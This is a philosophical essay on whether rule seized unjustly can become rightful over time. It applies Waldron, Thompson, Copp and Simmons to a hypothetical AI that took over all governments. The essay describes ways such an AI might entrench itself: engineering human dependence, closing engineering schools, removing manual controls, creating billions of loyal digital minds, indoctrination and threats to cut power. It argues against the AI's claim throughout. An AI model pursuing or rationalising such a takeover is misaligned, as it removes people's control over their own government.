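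Ana's grandmother also could not leave her a vote, because the right to vote ends at death under any government. Ana would have had her own vote as a citizen. If she has inherited a claim to self-government, she must have inherited it some other way.

### What people can ask of those who come after them

The philosopher Janna Thompson doubted that descendants could simply inherit reparation as they inherit property. Like Waldron, she thought nobody could know what the ancestors would have done with their property had they kept it. She added that inheritance would give descendants nothing for their ancestors' murder or torture. From 2001 she developed another account, starting from people's interest in what happens after their death.

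Most people care about something that will outlast them, such as their children, a cause or a community. Thompson argues that caring about such things is central to a meaningful life, so a liberal society should make it possible to pursue them. She concludes that people can make some demands on their successors. For example, we can demand that nobody spread malicious lies about us after we die. This demand can be justified even if lies don't harm the dead, because living people couldn't confidently devote themselves to long projects if their successors were free to spread such lies.

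A society can meet such demands only through institutions that last for generations. Its citizens therefore have to keep the agreements their predecessors made and make up for the wrongs they did to other communities, whose members likewise inherit claims from their own predecessors. Thompson counts families among these communities. In her view, American slavery wronged family lines as well as individuals, so living members of those families can have a claim.

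She admits that the step from caring about the future to making demands on it is her most controversial one, and she limits what people may demand. She holds that parents may not demand that their children keep their religion, and that nobody may demand that others continue his or her projects.

This account fits the example fairly well. Many people in year 0 presumably wanted to pass on a country that governed itself. They couldn't require Ana's generation to keep the old constitution, but they could plausibly ask that her generation have the chance to decide, and the AI took that chance away. They didn't need to know who Ana would be, just as a man doesn't need to know who his grandchildren will be to leave them money.

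Thompson's limit also protects Ana's contemporaries if they would rather keep the AI, because the dead can ask that the living be given the choice but can't make it for them. But the account requires Ana to belong to a community that existed in year 0 and still exists.

### Keeping the name and losing the function

One way to try to avoid the non-identity problem is to make a group the claimant, since groups usually outlive their members. In *Historic Injustice, Group Membership and Harm to Individuals*, Ori Herstein (2009) instead keeps individuals as the claimants and argues that they are harmed through their membership in a wronged group.

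Heyd thinks the same problem arises for groups. Some groups exist only because of the wrong, and his clearest case is African Americans, who became a people through slavery. Others existed before it but have changed so much that their present members belong to the group as it is now, not to the one that suffered the wrong.

On the first of these tests, "the people whom the AI rules" could not complain about the seizure, because it created them as a group. But this would only prevent them from claiming compensation. Heyd says in a note that even if the events for which Palestinians might seek damages had created them as a people, they would still have a full right to self-determination now. The same would presumably be true of a people that an AI had brought together.

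Waldron is concerned with what a group does, because a group can keep its name while losing the function that justified its claim. In the nineteenth century, settlers unjustly took fishing rights from Maori groups that had fed their members partly by fishing. The groups still exist under their old names, but wages and the welfare state now support most of their members. Many Maori have also moved to cities, where new bodies called Urban Maori Authorities represent them. Waldron is sceptical about returning the fishing rights to the traditional groups, and asks whether the urban authorities should then receive compensation too.

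The argument has some force against a group that wants the fish only because it once had them, but it is weaker if the group always existed for more than feeding people. A family that no longer needs its farm for food is still the same family, and might want the farm for other reasons. In *Responding to historical injustices*, Santiago Truccone (2024) discusses the Indigenous peoples of Argentina, whose lands the state seized in the nineteenth-century campaigns known as the Conquest of the Desert. He argues that a change in a group's identity needn't count in favour of supersession, and that it is enough for reparation if the group that suffered the injustice has survived.

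Jeff Spinner-Halev, an American political theorist who writes about *enduring injustice*, replied to Waldron in 2022 that Indigenous peoples may see the colonial state as the same agent that broke its treaties with their ancestors. If the state also continues to work badly for them, they have little reason to accept it as legitimate. Waldron answered that this matters for deciding whether supersession has occurred in a particular case, but doesn't refute the thesis. In the example, the AI works well for most people, but it is undoubtedly the same agent that seized power.

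A wrongdoer may also have caused a group to change. Miller (2024), in *Compensation for Historic Injustice*, urges caution about reducing compensation for victims who responded badly to a wrong, partly because the wrong may have destroyed their ability to act as a group. *Reparations Reconstructed*, which is sceptical about group claims in general, objects that some ways of identifying wronged groups would let further injustices eliminate a group's right to reparations.

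The AI dissolved every government in year 0. If that had ended the governments' claims, the AI could have escaped its obligations by dissolving the institutions it owed them to. So the disappearance of the old institutions can't by itself settle the matter in the AI's favour.

### Who could ask for the power back

Even so, the old states are poor claimants in year 100. They have no officials and no living citizens who ever voted, and the AI has taken over nearly everything they did. States also exist for the sake of the people they govern, so they held their claim to rule on those people's behalf. When Poland regained independence in 1918, after 123 years of partition, the Poles set up a republic instead of restoring the monarchy that the partitions had destroyed.

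Peoples are better placed to inherit a claim. The Poles remained a people for more than a century after losing their state, and some peoples could last as long under an AI's rule. A people that still has its own language and customs and thinks of itself as one people meets Truccone's test, and can plausibly receive what earlier members wanted to pass on.

But earlier takings had partly shaped the political map of year 0. If the AI returned the South Island to a restored New Zealand government, the Ngai Tahu could reasonably say it had returned power to the wrong people. And after a century of shared systems and free movement, many individuals, including Ana, might not belong to any particular people.

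If the claim belongs to humanity as a whole, people born after the takeover share in it. Humanity existed before the seizure, and losing members to other groups can't dissolve it. But humanity never governed anything. There was no world government in year 0, so the AI has no office to hand back. Bales's idea of disenfranchisement suggests a less formal loss: human beings between them used to make the decisions that shaped civilisation, though often badly and very unequally. The AI could take that power from them even though they had never held it as a single body.

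Unlike Thompson's communities, humanity also can't negotiate, sign an agreement or accept an apology. This needn't stop it from having a claim, since a baby can own a house without being able to sign for it. But a baby needs someone to act for it, and so would humanity. The AI could hardly appoint that representative, so the people of year 100 would have to choose one, possibly through bodies that nobody had thought of in year 0. Waldron mentions the Urban Maori Authorities to cast doubt on returning fishing rights to the traditional groups. The Authorities also show that people can set up new institutions to represent them when the old ones no longer fit the way they live.

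## Waldron in 2004: wrongs still under way, and circumstances the wrongdoer creates

People in year 1, unlike those in year 100, are still living through the seizure, and they might reasonably ask whether the AI's position will become just if it holds on for long enough. Waldron faced a similar question in 2004, when he applied the supersession thesis to the conflict between Israelis and Palestinians. His earlier examples were more than a century old, so only the remedy was left to discuss. The injustices he now considered were still going on or within living memory.

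Waldron mentions that he is himself the descendant of settlers in New Zealand, and says he is sure that this affects his views.

### The settlements and the right of return

Israel occupied the West Bank and other territories in the 1967 war, and Israeli settlers have established communities there since. Waldron assumes for the sake of argument that establishing these settlements was unjust, though he also thinks this is undeniable. He noticed that people on both sides seemed to have something like his thesis in mind. Settlers looked forward to the day when the world would have to accept the settlements, and their opponents wanted to stop the settlements quickly because they feared that day would come.

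Waldron concludes that the thesis could in principle come to apply to the settlements, but the circumstances that mattered in New Zealand were missing. The settlers, unlike New Zealanders of European descent, lived within a day's walk of a state that would take them in. Many also hoped to extend that state's borders and didn't see themselves as stranded.

Waldron treats the presence of Jewish people in Israel itself differently. Some critics think the establishment of the state in 1948 was unjust, but he says that either the settlement there was not unjust to begin with or later circumstances have long since superseded any injustice. Generations of Israelis now have nowhere to return to, and driving them out would be catastrophically unjust.

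This doesn't settle whether the Palestinians who lost their homes in 1948 and afterwards have a right to return, because both groups might be able to live in the same country. Waldron assumes that expelling them was wrong, so anyone who thinks their right has lapsed must show that keeping them out has since become just. He mainly considers the argument that a large return would threaten Israel's character as a Jewish state, but doesn't say whether it succeeds. Philosophers disagree about whether every people is entitled to its own state, and most modern states contain several peoples. But the Holocaust and the long history of antisemitism give Jews a special claim to a secure homeland. Waldron also asks how far the refugees' attachment to the land has changed, and leaves that open too.

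In *Settlement, expulsion, and return*, Anna Stilz likewise asks separately when it is wrong to settle in an inhabited country and whether a settler country should ever undo that wrong by enforcing repatriation. Someone could be sure that people should not have come and still think that nobody should now make them leave.

Waldron accepts that the thesis may validate the results of successful ethnic cleansing, a consequence he calls "challenging and perhaps distressing". He thinks people should oppose ethnic cleansing while it is happening, and courts should punish those responsible. But if the expelled population has no real prospect of returning, the population of the territory has changed, and he thinks justice has to respond to the change.

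In these terms, year 1 of the example is much more like the settlements than like New Zealand. The AI could presumably hand back the armed forces and the payment systems within months, and nobody would go hungry. It could also go back to whatever it was doing before it seized power.

### Stranded at somebody else's waterhole

In the second waterhole scenario, F's people need G's water only because of the drought, and would have needed it even if they had not forced their way in. In a third scenario, the invasion is part of the reason they need it.

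F's people again force their way to G's waterhole, but this time they settle nearby. Then the drought comes. If they had stayed at home, they could have moved to another waterhole when their own dried up, but that one is now too far to walk to. So G has to share with them, at least until they can practicably move elsewhere.

G might object that F's people brought this on themselves. Waldron grants that the invaders may deserve less because of what they did. But he points to their infant children, many of whom would die on the way to the other waterhole. The children are there only because of the invasion, but they took no part in it. He concludes that the circumstances that supersede an injustice can include ones the injustice produced.

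That seems right about the children. If a burglar leaves a baby in your kitchen, you have to feed the baby, but you don't have to let the burglar keep the kitchen. Kimberley Brownlee (2020), in *Getting Rights out of Wrongs*, argues that some wrongs, though not all, create new moral rights, either for the wrongdoer or for other people. The children's right to the water comes from what their parents did, and it is much easier to accept than a right that the parents get from their own wrongdoing.

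In *The supersession thesis, climate change, and the rights of future people* (Truccone-Borgogno 2022), Santiago Truccone uses the third scenario in an argument about climate change. In his example, the industrialised North and the developing South share a budget of 300 units of emissions across three generations. Each generation of each group needs 25 units to meet its basic needs and is entitled to 50. The North's first generation uses 100. The South's first generation and both groups' second generations use 50 each, which leaves only 50 units for the two groups to share in the third.

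The South's third generation was entitled to 50 units of its own. But if it took everything that was left, the North's third generation couldn't meet its basic needs. Truccone-Borgogno concludes that the South has lost its right to half of those units, though the North may still owe it compensation.

The obvious objection is that nature caused the drought, whereas people caused this shortage. He replies that the North's first generation didn't cause all of it, because everyone else's innocent emissions also used up the budget. This reply leaves open what we should say when a wrongdoer causes the whole change.

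It also doesn't seem to identify what matters. Everyone else kept to their share, so the shortage is entirely the fault of the North's first generation, even if other people's emissions were among its causes. His conclusion is plausible because the North's third generation needs 25 units and hasn't wasted any. That would be just as true if their grandparents had burned every missing unit alone and on purpose.

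### A reward for holding on

Critics often say that the thesis creates a *moral hazard*, meaning that it encourages bad behaviour by shielding people from the consequences. If an injustice can become just, wrongdoers have a reason to prolong it until it does.

Waldron's main reply is that the thesis doesn't change what anybody should do about an injustice now. If an act would be unjust, people shouldn't do it, and others should stop anyone who tries. If someone has already done it, people should immediately do everything possible to reverse the result. He says the possibility that the situation might one day become just isn't even "the scintilla of a reason" for leaving it alone.

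He thinks the prospect of supersession may even strengthen the case for acting early. Victims who foresee that their claim will lapse may suffer additional despair, which makes the injustice worse while it lasts. In the example, people in year 1 who foresaw the dependence of year 60 would have an especially strong reason to act before it arrived.

A more difficult version of the objection is that perhaps we should refuse to recognise supersession even where it has occurred, to deter the next wrongdoer. Waldron compares this to hanging an innocent man to prevent worse crimes. If justice now requires G to share its water, turning people away to set an example is an injustice, and we may not use it as a means of deterrence. In a footnote he admits that his argument treats the demands of justice as fixed, not as something we may adjust to get better results overall.

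Lukas Meyer and the political scientist Timothy Waligore answer that we can also consider the thesis as part of a public conception of justice, meaning principles that people know about and that are meant to regulate their behaviour. Any plausible conception may create some bad incentives, but we can still judge one better than another because of its effects on what people do.

These incentives would matter more for an AI than for settlers. A settler may hope that his grandchildren will hold the land justly, whereas the AI could hope to do so itself, and a century may not be a long wait for it.

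Waldron's comparison with the innocent man is also less persuasive here. Refusing water to F's children would punish people who had done nothing wrong. Refusing to recognise the AI as the rightful ruler would deprive it of something only if it had a claim to rule, and the needs of innocent people don't give it one. So a society could adopt a public rule that people may accept food from a usurper, but that circumstances the usurper contrived never count towards its right to rule. The society could enforce this rule without starving or wronging anyone.

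It might deter an AI that cared about having a right to rule, but it is less likely to deter one that only wanted power, because that AI would have had what it wanted since year 0.

### Winning first and making peace afterwards

Waldron considers another way force might affect what is just, drawn from Hume's view that property began as something like a truce. In Hume's account, people grab things and fight over them until a stable pattern emerges. They then notice that everyone would gain if the fighting stopped, so each leaves the others what they hold, provided they do the same. If the truce lasts, the things people hold become their property.

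On Hume's view, we can't call anyone's holdings just or unjust before such a convention exists, so there would be no injustice to supersede. Waldron adapts the argument to get around this. Suppose one convention determined who owned what in the occupied territories before 1967, and the war removed the forces that upheld it. Settlers then take land, which is unjust by the old convention, but they hope that taking it will influence the next one. When a new convention forms, it is likely to recognise some of their holdings as just.

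In the waterhole cases, only the facts change and the principles of justice stay the same, but here the rules of property change too.

The argument describes what may happen when the conflict ends, and doesn't justify what the settlers are doing in the meantime. It also gives them no grounds to complain when Palestinian militants attack them, since the militants are trying to influence the same balance of forces. Waldron notes that people may condemn the attacks on other grounds.

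An AI that relied on this argument likewise couldn't complain about the people who resisted in year 0, or about anyone who sabotaged its data centres in year 40, because they too were contributing to the balance of forces.

But the peace of year 100 is probably not the kind of truce Hume describes, in which each side holds back because the other does, and both gain from it. If the AI controls every army and people have no way to hurt it, it gains nothing from their restraint. They may be quiet because resistance is hopeless rather than because they have made a bargain.

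If the AI still needed human labour or feared human anger, as a ruler in Bales's Goldilocks zone would, people would have something to bargain with. But they might well win a large share of government, so even this scenario doesn't obviously help an AI that wants to keep governing alone.

### Filling in the well

Waldron ends by answering the complaint that his arguments belong to power politics and have little to do with morality. He says the thesis is a response to the presence of thirsty people near the water, not to the violence that brought them there. A fact established by violence is still a fact. If a principle gives water to anyone who is thirsty, it applies to thirsty invaders too, unless it makes an exception for people who became thirsty through their own wrongdoing. We have to settle whether it does by thinking about that principle, not by appealing to a general distaste for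 violence. He adds that he is "far from adamant" that his analysis is correct.

Whether a principle should contain such an exception may depend on how the circumstances changed. The change can come from outside, like the drought. It can be a by-product of the wrong, as when invaders who only wanted more water end up stranding their children. Or the wrongdoer can engineer it to make the wrong irreversible. Waldron's waterhole stories contain no engineered change, though some of the settlers he describes hoped to bring one about.

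Suppose F's people fill in their own waterhole with rocks and burn the carts that could have carried them to another, so that G can't send them home. Their children are as thirsty as they were in the third scenario, and G has to give them water whatever their parents' motive was.

The parents probably shouldn't die of thirst either, but they can't complain if G makes them drink last, or sends them to dig the rocks out of their old waterhole as soon as the rains return. A fairly narrow exception seems right. Someone who creates a need in order to defeat a claim still has to satisfy the claim as soon as he can without making innocent people suffer.

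In the example, it isn't clear how people came to depend on the AI by year 60. Perhaps the AI ran the power stations so well that young people chose other careers. Or perhaps it closed the engineering schools and removed the manual controls so that nobody could ever replace it. It might be hard to tell from outside which had happened, especially since the AI keeps the records.

The difference may matter less than it seems. F's people had no control over the drought, but the AI watched the dependence grow for sixty years. On Waldron's view, the seizure should have been reversed immediately, and nobody was better placed to reverse it than the AI. It could have started training human engineers in year 5. Even if the AI never planned the dependence, the dependence resulted partly from its continued failure to do what it should have done.

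Suppose a safe handover takes twenty years. If the AI begins in year 60, it finishes in year 80. If it does nothing, it can truthfully say in year 80, and again in year 100, that a safe handover would take another twenty years. In Waldron's story, G has to share only until F's people can leave, and F's people aren't deliberately keeping the other waterhole out of reach. But the AI decides whether human beings will ever be able to manage without it, so it can't excuse its delay by pointing to their dependence.

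The AI also makes the law, which gives it another way to create new circumstances. Waldron follows the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham in holding that people's expectations about property come mostly from the law. If the law wrongly supports unjust possession at first, it may later have to continue doing so because too many people have come to rely on that support. Waldron regards this as a reason for governments not to support unjust possession in the first place.

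By year 60, people have bought houses, taken jobs and signed contracts under the AI's laws. A new government would have to respect most of these arrangements. But it could let a family keep its house and still remove the AI from office, just as new governments usually keep most of the laws of the governments they replace.

The AI's case is strongest if the dependence can never end, say because its systems have become too complicated for human beings ever to run. Even then, needing the AI's work wouldn't require people to let it govern, just as a town with only one doctor doesn't have to make her mayor. Running a complicated system involves some discretion, so people might have to leave many technical decisions to the AI, but that falls well short of letting it decide everything.

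If the AI threatened to cut off the electricity unless people also let it govern, they might have to give in. Parents may likewise be right to pay a kidnapper, perhaps only because of his threat, but it doesn't follow that he is entitled to the money.

### Twenty million new inhabitants

An AI could make a stronger argument by adding to the population. Suppose that in year 70 it creates twenty million *digital minds*, computer programs with experiences and interests that matter morally as much as a person's. The minds run on computers that the AI controls, and a human government that took over the computers might switch them off. It is an open question whether such minds are possible, and if they aren't, the AI can't make this argument.

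These minds are in much the same position as F's children. They didn't seize anything, and they have nowhere else to go. Stilz holds that settling in another country is wrong when the settlers come intending to colonise the people there against their will. The AI may have intended something like that when it made the minds, but the minds didn't. If Waldron accepts that an expulsion can change what justice requires by changing who lives in a place, he can hardly ignore twenty million new inhabitants because of their creator's motives.

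So his argument still holds when the wrongdoer engineers the circumstances in this way, at least for the minds themselves. They have a claim to enough electricity and computing power to go on living. Switching them off to restore the world of year 0 would be a massacre with two thousand times as many victims as the AI's.

The digital minds' claims also reach further than a thirsty person's claim to water. Human beings can learn to run power stations again, but nobody can decently destroy twenty million minds. If those minds have to live under a government, they should presumably have some say in it. A restored government of human beings alone would rule them without their authorization, which is what people had complained about since year 0. Authority would have to go to human beings and digital minds together. This would partly supersede the old claim, and the AI would have brought it about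 deliberately.

It still wouldn't make the AI their ruler. The minds need protection from a hostile human government, but constitutional rights, independent courts and control over their own hardware might provide it. If for some time only the AI could keep them safe, that would be a reason to leave it in charge of protecting them, which it could do without also running everybody's schools and armies.

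This is more troubling if the AI creates more minds. Twenty million minds among several billion people would rarely decide an election, but an AI might be able to make twenty billion, all of whom like its rule. Miller's objection to demands based on population growth has some force against the AI, but much less against minds that had no part in the decision to create them. The AI can give up resources it would otherwise use for itself before anyone else has to give up theirs, and it can stop making more minds. A shared constitution could give each group a veto on certain questions, so that neither could take control by increasing its numbers.

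It would also matter what sort of minds they were. A new mind with its own aims is like one of F's infants. A copy of the AI that remembers planning the seizure, and would do it again, seems more like one of the invaders, even if it started running only in year 70. It might still have a claim not to be destroyed, but it couldn't expect the others to treat it as a newcomer who had no part in the seizure.

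## From land to government: whether unjustly seized rule can become rightful

In *Supersession and Sovereignty*, a lecture he gave in August 2006 and posted online in 2013, Waldron turned from who may use farms and waterholes to who may give orders. If settlers or a foreign army unjustly overthrew the people governing a country, could the government they set up later come to hold its power rightfully? Of Waldron's writings on supersession, this lecture is the closest to the case of an AI takeover.

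### Two ways of giving power back

Someone who demands reversion might want power returned to the regime that lost it. This happened in Kuwait, which Iraq invaded in August 1990. After a coalition drove the Iraqis out early in 1991, the emir and his ministers came home and went on governing. Or they might want power returned to the people, who can then set up whatever government they like. Waldron's example of this is the Baltic states. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, and by the time they regained independence in 1991, most of the politicians of 1940 were dead.

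Waldron objects to the first kind of reversion because the old institutions may no longer fit. A council that settled disputes among a few thousand farmers isn't equipped to run a port or a central bank, even if it was overthrown unjustly. This hardly mattered in Kuwait, because only seven months had passed.

There may also be no state left to return power to. In *The Idea of a Legitimate State*, Copp (1999) imagines a drug-smuggling cartel that overthrows the elected government of a country, Exemplar, and sets up a dictatorship. The smugglers had no moral power to cancel Exemplar's right to rule, but they destroyed Exemplar, which ended the period in which it had that right. For Copp, a state consists of the offices of government and the people who fill them. Kuwait's ministers kept their offices going from Saudi Arabia, but by year 100 of the example, nobody has filled the old states' offices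 for a century.

Returning power to the people avoids both problems, since they can design new institutions. Waldron objects that a people restored to power may now end up ruling over others. The peoples who governed Australia and New Zealand before the British arrived are now minorities there. If they regained their former authority, they would govern millions of people who had no part in it.

Something like this happened on a smaller scale in the Baltic. After 1991, Estonia and Latvia gave citizenship automatically only to people who had been citizens before the Soviet annexation and to their descendants. More than a million others, many of them born there to parents who had moved in during Soviet times, lived under governments they couldn't vote for. Someone who thinks the annexation was a crime can still find this troubling.

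If everyone gets a vote, the newcomers may outvote the people who lost their self-government, and those people may reasonably say that they haven't got it back. So in a settled country, popular reversion tends either to exclude the newcomers or to give the original people much less than they lost.

An AI takeover doesn't create this dilemma. The people the AI rules in year 100 are descendants of the people it overthrew, and no settlers came with it. If they all got the vote, nobody would live under a government of strangers, except any digital minds the AI had made. The AI might object to being subject to other people's laws. If it has moral status, it could perhaps ask for legal protection and a vote, but only one vote among several billion.

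Waldron's objection to popular reversion is therefore much weaker against the subjects of an AI than against the Maori. Anyone defending the AI's rule needs a different argument, which can also be found in the lecture.

### Government as a fire brigade

Waldron compares a government to a fire brigade, which we judge by whether it can put out fires. We wouldn't send a crew away from a burning house because somebody stole the fire engine in our great-grandparents' time. People likewise need someone to keep the peace, settle disputes and organise things they can't organise separately. If the present institutions do this tolerably well for everyone who lives there, how they began seems to matter much less.

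Waldron finds support for this in Immanuel Kant, who held that people who can't avoid living side by side have a duty to submit to a common legal order, because nobody's rights are secure without one. A neighbour who stays outside the law threatens me even if he never harms me. The duty doesn't depend on whether the neighbours had a right to come. So the descendants of settlers and the descendants of the people they dispossessed ought to share institutions, although critics dispute that their current institutions are shared. Kant also thought that subjects must obey a new government even if it came to power through an unlawful revolution.

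The American philosopher John Rawls similarly argued that everyone has a natural duty to support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them, whether or not they ever agreed to do so. John Finnis, an Australian legal philosopher, based authority on the need for coordination. He argued that a community needs somebody to settle questions on which people must act together, and can't wait until everyone agrees on who that should be. A person or body that can in fact settle these questions therefore has at least presumptive authority to do so.

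The AI does well by this standard in year 100, when it has long been the world's only provider of essential services such as firefighting.

But the AI would also have done well in year 1, when it already controlled everything and was governing decently. If effective and decent government is enough for rightful rule, the AI's rule became rightful about as soon as people stopped resisting, and the changes of the next hundred years made no difference. That can't be what Waldron wants, because he insists that people should reverse an injustice immediately if they can.

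These two positions are consistent if we read the fire-brigade argument as being about how people should treat a government while it is there. It gives them a reason to obey ordinary laws and not to wreck the institutions they depend on, but it needn't imply anything about who should govern next. International law treats military occupation in roughly this way. An occupying army has to keep order, and the inhabitants do well to obey its traffic rules, but the army doesn't acquire sovereignty by keeping order well.

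The comparison with a fire brigade also leaves out that a brigade has one fairly narrow job and answers to somebody else. A town council judges its work, sets its budget, hears complaints and can dismiss the chief. If the brigade also wrote the building code, judged arson cases, owned the only newspaper and had abolished the council, knowing how quickly it arrived at fires would not be enough to judge it.

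The AI in the example is like that fire brigade. People in year 100 need its services, which gives them a good reason to let it keep running the water and power systems but a much weaker reason to let it make all the laws.

The AI could reply that making laws is one of the services people need, because cities, courts and power companies will disagree and somebody must make the final decision. That seems right, and it is a large part of Kant's point. But it supports the AI's rule only if nobody else could do the job tolerably, and human beings did it before year 0, sometimes well and sometimes badly.

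The results of restoring human government might be much worse than mixed. Suppose the AI had convincing evidence that a restored government would start a war within twenty years and kill fifty million people. People would then have a very strong reason to leave the AI in place, and it might even be wrong to remove it. But this wouldn't give the AI a right to rule, just as a gambler's bank card still belongs to him even if he would be wise to leave it with the brother who took it.

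### Whether serving people well gives anyone a right to rule them

Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, draws the general distinction behind the bank card example. He argues that whether a state is good to have and whether it has a right to rule are separate questions, though political philosophers often use the same arguments for both. *Justifying* a kind of state means showing that it is morally acceptable and better for people than having no state. A particular state is *legitimate* if it has the exclusive right to impose new duties on its subjects, to be obeyed, and to enforce those duties by coercion.

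Simmons compares states with businesses. A company may be honest, efficient and a great benefit to its customers, but this doesn't entitle it to enrol you as a customer and send you a bill. Similarly, someone who does you a kindness you didn't ask for doesn't gain the right to tell you what to do. Simmons thinks that a state can gain rights over a particular person only through something in their shared history, which he, following Locke, takes to be the person's free and informed consent.

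Copp rejects the view that legitimacy requires consent, but one of his examples supports Simmons's point about benefits. When one country reduces its air pollution, people downwind in the next country breathe cleaner air too. Nobody would say this gives the first country a right to their obedience.

Simmons thinks Kant's argument has a gap. Even if everyone has a duty to respect other people's rights, and rights are secure only where there is a state, it isn't clear why any given person has to join one, since a state can protect its willing members even if a few people stay out and leave others alone. It also isn't clear why someone who ought to join some state ought to obey the particular one that claims her. Rawls's duty to support just institutions has the same difficulty. If the duty is general, it covers just institutions everywhere, so it gives her no more reason to pay taxes to her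 own state than to send the money to a needier one abroad.

This is persuasive when few people opt out, but less so when the whole system fails unless nearly everyone takes part, as rationing might during a famine. Simmons says that a state that can survive only by forcing unwilling people to take part has no right to survive that way. That sounds harsh if people will starve, but he also allows that someone can be bound to obey a state when accepting membership is the only way to fulfil another moral duty.

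This exception could matter a lot in year 60. If a lorry driver's refusal to follow the AI's delivery schedule would leave a town without food, he ought to follow it. But he owes this to the people in the town, and the reason covers only the deliveries, so it doesn't require him to obey the AI's law about what he may publish.

Simmons adds that a state may be justified in particular actions even if it is neither legitimate nor a good thing to have. He thinks that even the Nazi government was justified in punishing rapists, because anyone may restrain a rapist. Similarly, the AI can be justified in arresting murderers and keeping the hospitals running in year 100 without having any right to rule, and people who don't recognise its authority still must not sabotage the hospitals. So Simmons can accept nearly everything that makes the fire-brigade argument attractive without accepting that the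 AI rules rightfully.

The AI might point out that its subjects accept its authority, which is what many social scientists, following Max Weber, mean by legitimacy. Simmons objects that legitimacy ought to be a fact about the state, not about its subjects. This definition would also allow a state to produce its own legitimacy by indoctrination or mind control. An AI that has run communications since before almost everyone was born could do this with little lying, by raising people who had never heard a serious argument for any other arrangement.

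Simmons notes that people can also make the opposite mistake. If they are deceived or foolish, they may withhold support from a state that has a right to rule them. So we would learn little about an AI's right to rule from an opinion poll taken 100 years after its takeover, whatever the result.

### Asking people one at a time

If consent is what matters, the AI could try to get it. Simmons holds that a state can be legitimate with respect to one person and illegitimate with respect to her neighbour. Ana, born in year 50, could make the AI her rightful ruler by freely agreeing to its rule, but her consent wouldn't bind anyone else.

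Her agreement would be free only if she had a real alternative. Simmons lists several ways existing states could make membership more voluntary. They could offer different kinds of citizenship, including a status for residents who don't want to be citizens, and help people who want to emigrate. They could also give people better information and a formal occasion to choose.

If an AI ruled the whole world, nobody could emigrate to escape its rule. But it could set aside some good land, hand over the infrastructure there, and let anyone move there to live under a human government. Human states rarely do this, partly because they would lose land and taxpayers they need. The loss might hardly matter to the AI. If most people then chose to stay under its rule, that would be some evidence that they consented to it. If the AI has offered no such option in a hundred years, it can't claim that people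 have chosen its rule.

Copp thinks that territory is a serious problem for views based on consent. If a state's territory were just the land of the people who have agreed to its laws, a woman with a large estate in the middle of one country could make it part of another by committing herself to obey that country's laws. If Ana's neighbours could all do this, the AI's jurisdiction would soon have many gaps, and adjoining properties could be under different laws. Setting aside a region avoids most of this, but then people have to move house to escape the AI's authority, and some of them will think that the AI should move instead.

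On Simmons's view, even if everyone alive in year 0 had invited the AI to take power, it would have no more right to rule Ana than it has in the example. She still would not have agreed to anything, and she isn't bound by what her grandparents agreed to. A follower of Simmons can therefore reject the AI's authority over her without deciding whether the wrong of year 0 has faded.

But most people in Denmark have never consented to the Danish state either. Simmons accepts that no existing state is legitimate with respect to even a majority of its subjects. The AI could then argue that it is no worse than existing states. Simmons can reply that the AI is worse in degree, because states become more legitimate as they come closer to being voluntary associations, and Danes can vote, form parties and leave. Someone who thinks that Denmark plainly has a right to collect taxes will still want a theory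 under which Denmark's rule can be legitimate and the AI's might not be.

### The smugglers' grandchildren

Copp tries to provide such a theory. He points out that nearly every state owes its existence partly to force or fraud, so if a bad beginning were fatal, hardly any state would be legitimate. He also rejects the view that a legitimate state has a claim to its subjects' obedience. He analyses the right to rule as a bundle of rights, using distinctions that the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld drew in the early twentieth century. A legitimate state has roughly the following:

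1. A *privilege* to make and enforce laws within some sphere, meaning that it violates nobody's claims by doing so.
2. A *power* to give its residents new duties by passing laws that are within that sphere and morally innocent.
3. A privilege to control who enters its territory, except for people with a moral claim to live or travel there.
4. A *claim* that other states not interfere with its government.
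5. An *immunity*, meaning that no other state or person can cancel these rights.

These duties are *pro tanto*, meaning they count for something but more important considerations can outweigh them. The residents may have these duties, but they don't owe them *to* the state, just as someone may have a duty to help a stranger who has no right to demand it.

The smugglers had none of these rights the day before their coup, and winning didn't give them any. Copp writes that "Many things that we are good at doing we have no right to do," and he thinks the dictatorship would not at first have been legitimate even if it had served people's goals as well as the old government had.

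He raises a related problem for the view that a state gains its right to rule by serving justice. If a neighbouring state would serve justice equally well, this view gives no reason why it shouldn't take over. The same problem arises if, in year 100, a second AI overthrows the first overnight and keeps everything running. If good performance gives a ruler its right to rule, the second AI immediately has as strong a claim as the first ever had. The first AI would be in a weak position to object, since it came to power in much the same way.

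Copp does think that the cartel's state can be rehabilitated. If the smugglers' grandchildren gradually amend the constitution and introduce democracy and civil rights for everyone, their state plausibly becomes as legitimate as Exemplar was before the coup. Conversely, if a gang secretly takes control of a legitimate state, keeps the constitution and perverts it for its own purposes, the state plausibly loses its legitimacy despite its good beginning.

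That seems right, and it suggests a way for the AI to do the same. But in the story of the grandchildren, different people are in charge and they also run the state differently. The AI has no descendants to succeed it, so it can only change how it runs the state, and we need to know whether that would be enough.

We can test this by changing one thing at a time. If the smugglers never aged, and in year 60 introduced free elections and courts that could try them, they would still deserve punishment for the coup, but their state would seem as fully rehabilitated as in Copp's version. If instead they died and their grandchildren inherited the dictatorship and left it unchanged, the grandchildren would be innocent of the coup, but their subjects would have no more reason to accept the dictatorship than before. So the state's rehabilitation seems to depend almost entirely on the new constitution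 rather than on the old rulers' deaths.

This helps the AI in one way, because its long life doesn't stop the state it founded from becoming legitimate. But the AI can't benefit without the new constitution. If the voters could replace the AI, it would govern only with their permission, and if they couldn't, it would be more like the grandchildren who kept the dictatorship. Simmons points out that a legitimate state can have an illegitimate government, for instance one that took power by force. So even if the people of year 100 formed a legitimate state, the AI wouldn't necessarily be entitled to govern it.

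### What a society needs from its rulers

Copp derives a state's rights from a general theory of morality, rather than from consent or a clean history. He thinks a moral rule is justified if its acceptance in a society would help the society meet its basic needs, such as surviving, keeping internal harmony and living at peace with its neighbours. Modern societies do better with a state than without one, and states work better when people obey innocent laws voluntarily, because enforcement is expensive. So a rule that requires people to obey such laws is justified, and this rule gives the state the power to create duties.

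This improves on the fire-brigade argument by explaining how what a government achieves could create a duty to obey it. The conclusion is that we should presume states are legitimate, including some very bad ones. Copp thinks that nobody had a duty to obey the evil laws of Nazi Germany, but that people there did have a duty to buy a ticket before riding the underground.

It isn't clear that the argument denies the cartel a right to rule. Exemplar's people need traffic laws as much the day after the coup as the day before. Copp could say that a recent coup defeats the presumption, and his theory suggests a reason. If everyone accepted that whoever seizes power has the right to rule, a society could expect many seizures of power, which would damage its internal harmony. But this reason doesn't stop applying after any particular number of years. In Copp's own example, the grandchildren's reforms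 make the dictatorship legitimate, and he doesn't give a number of years after which it would have become legitimate without them.

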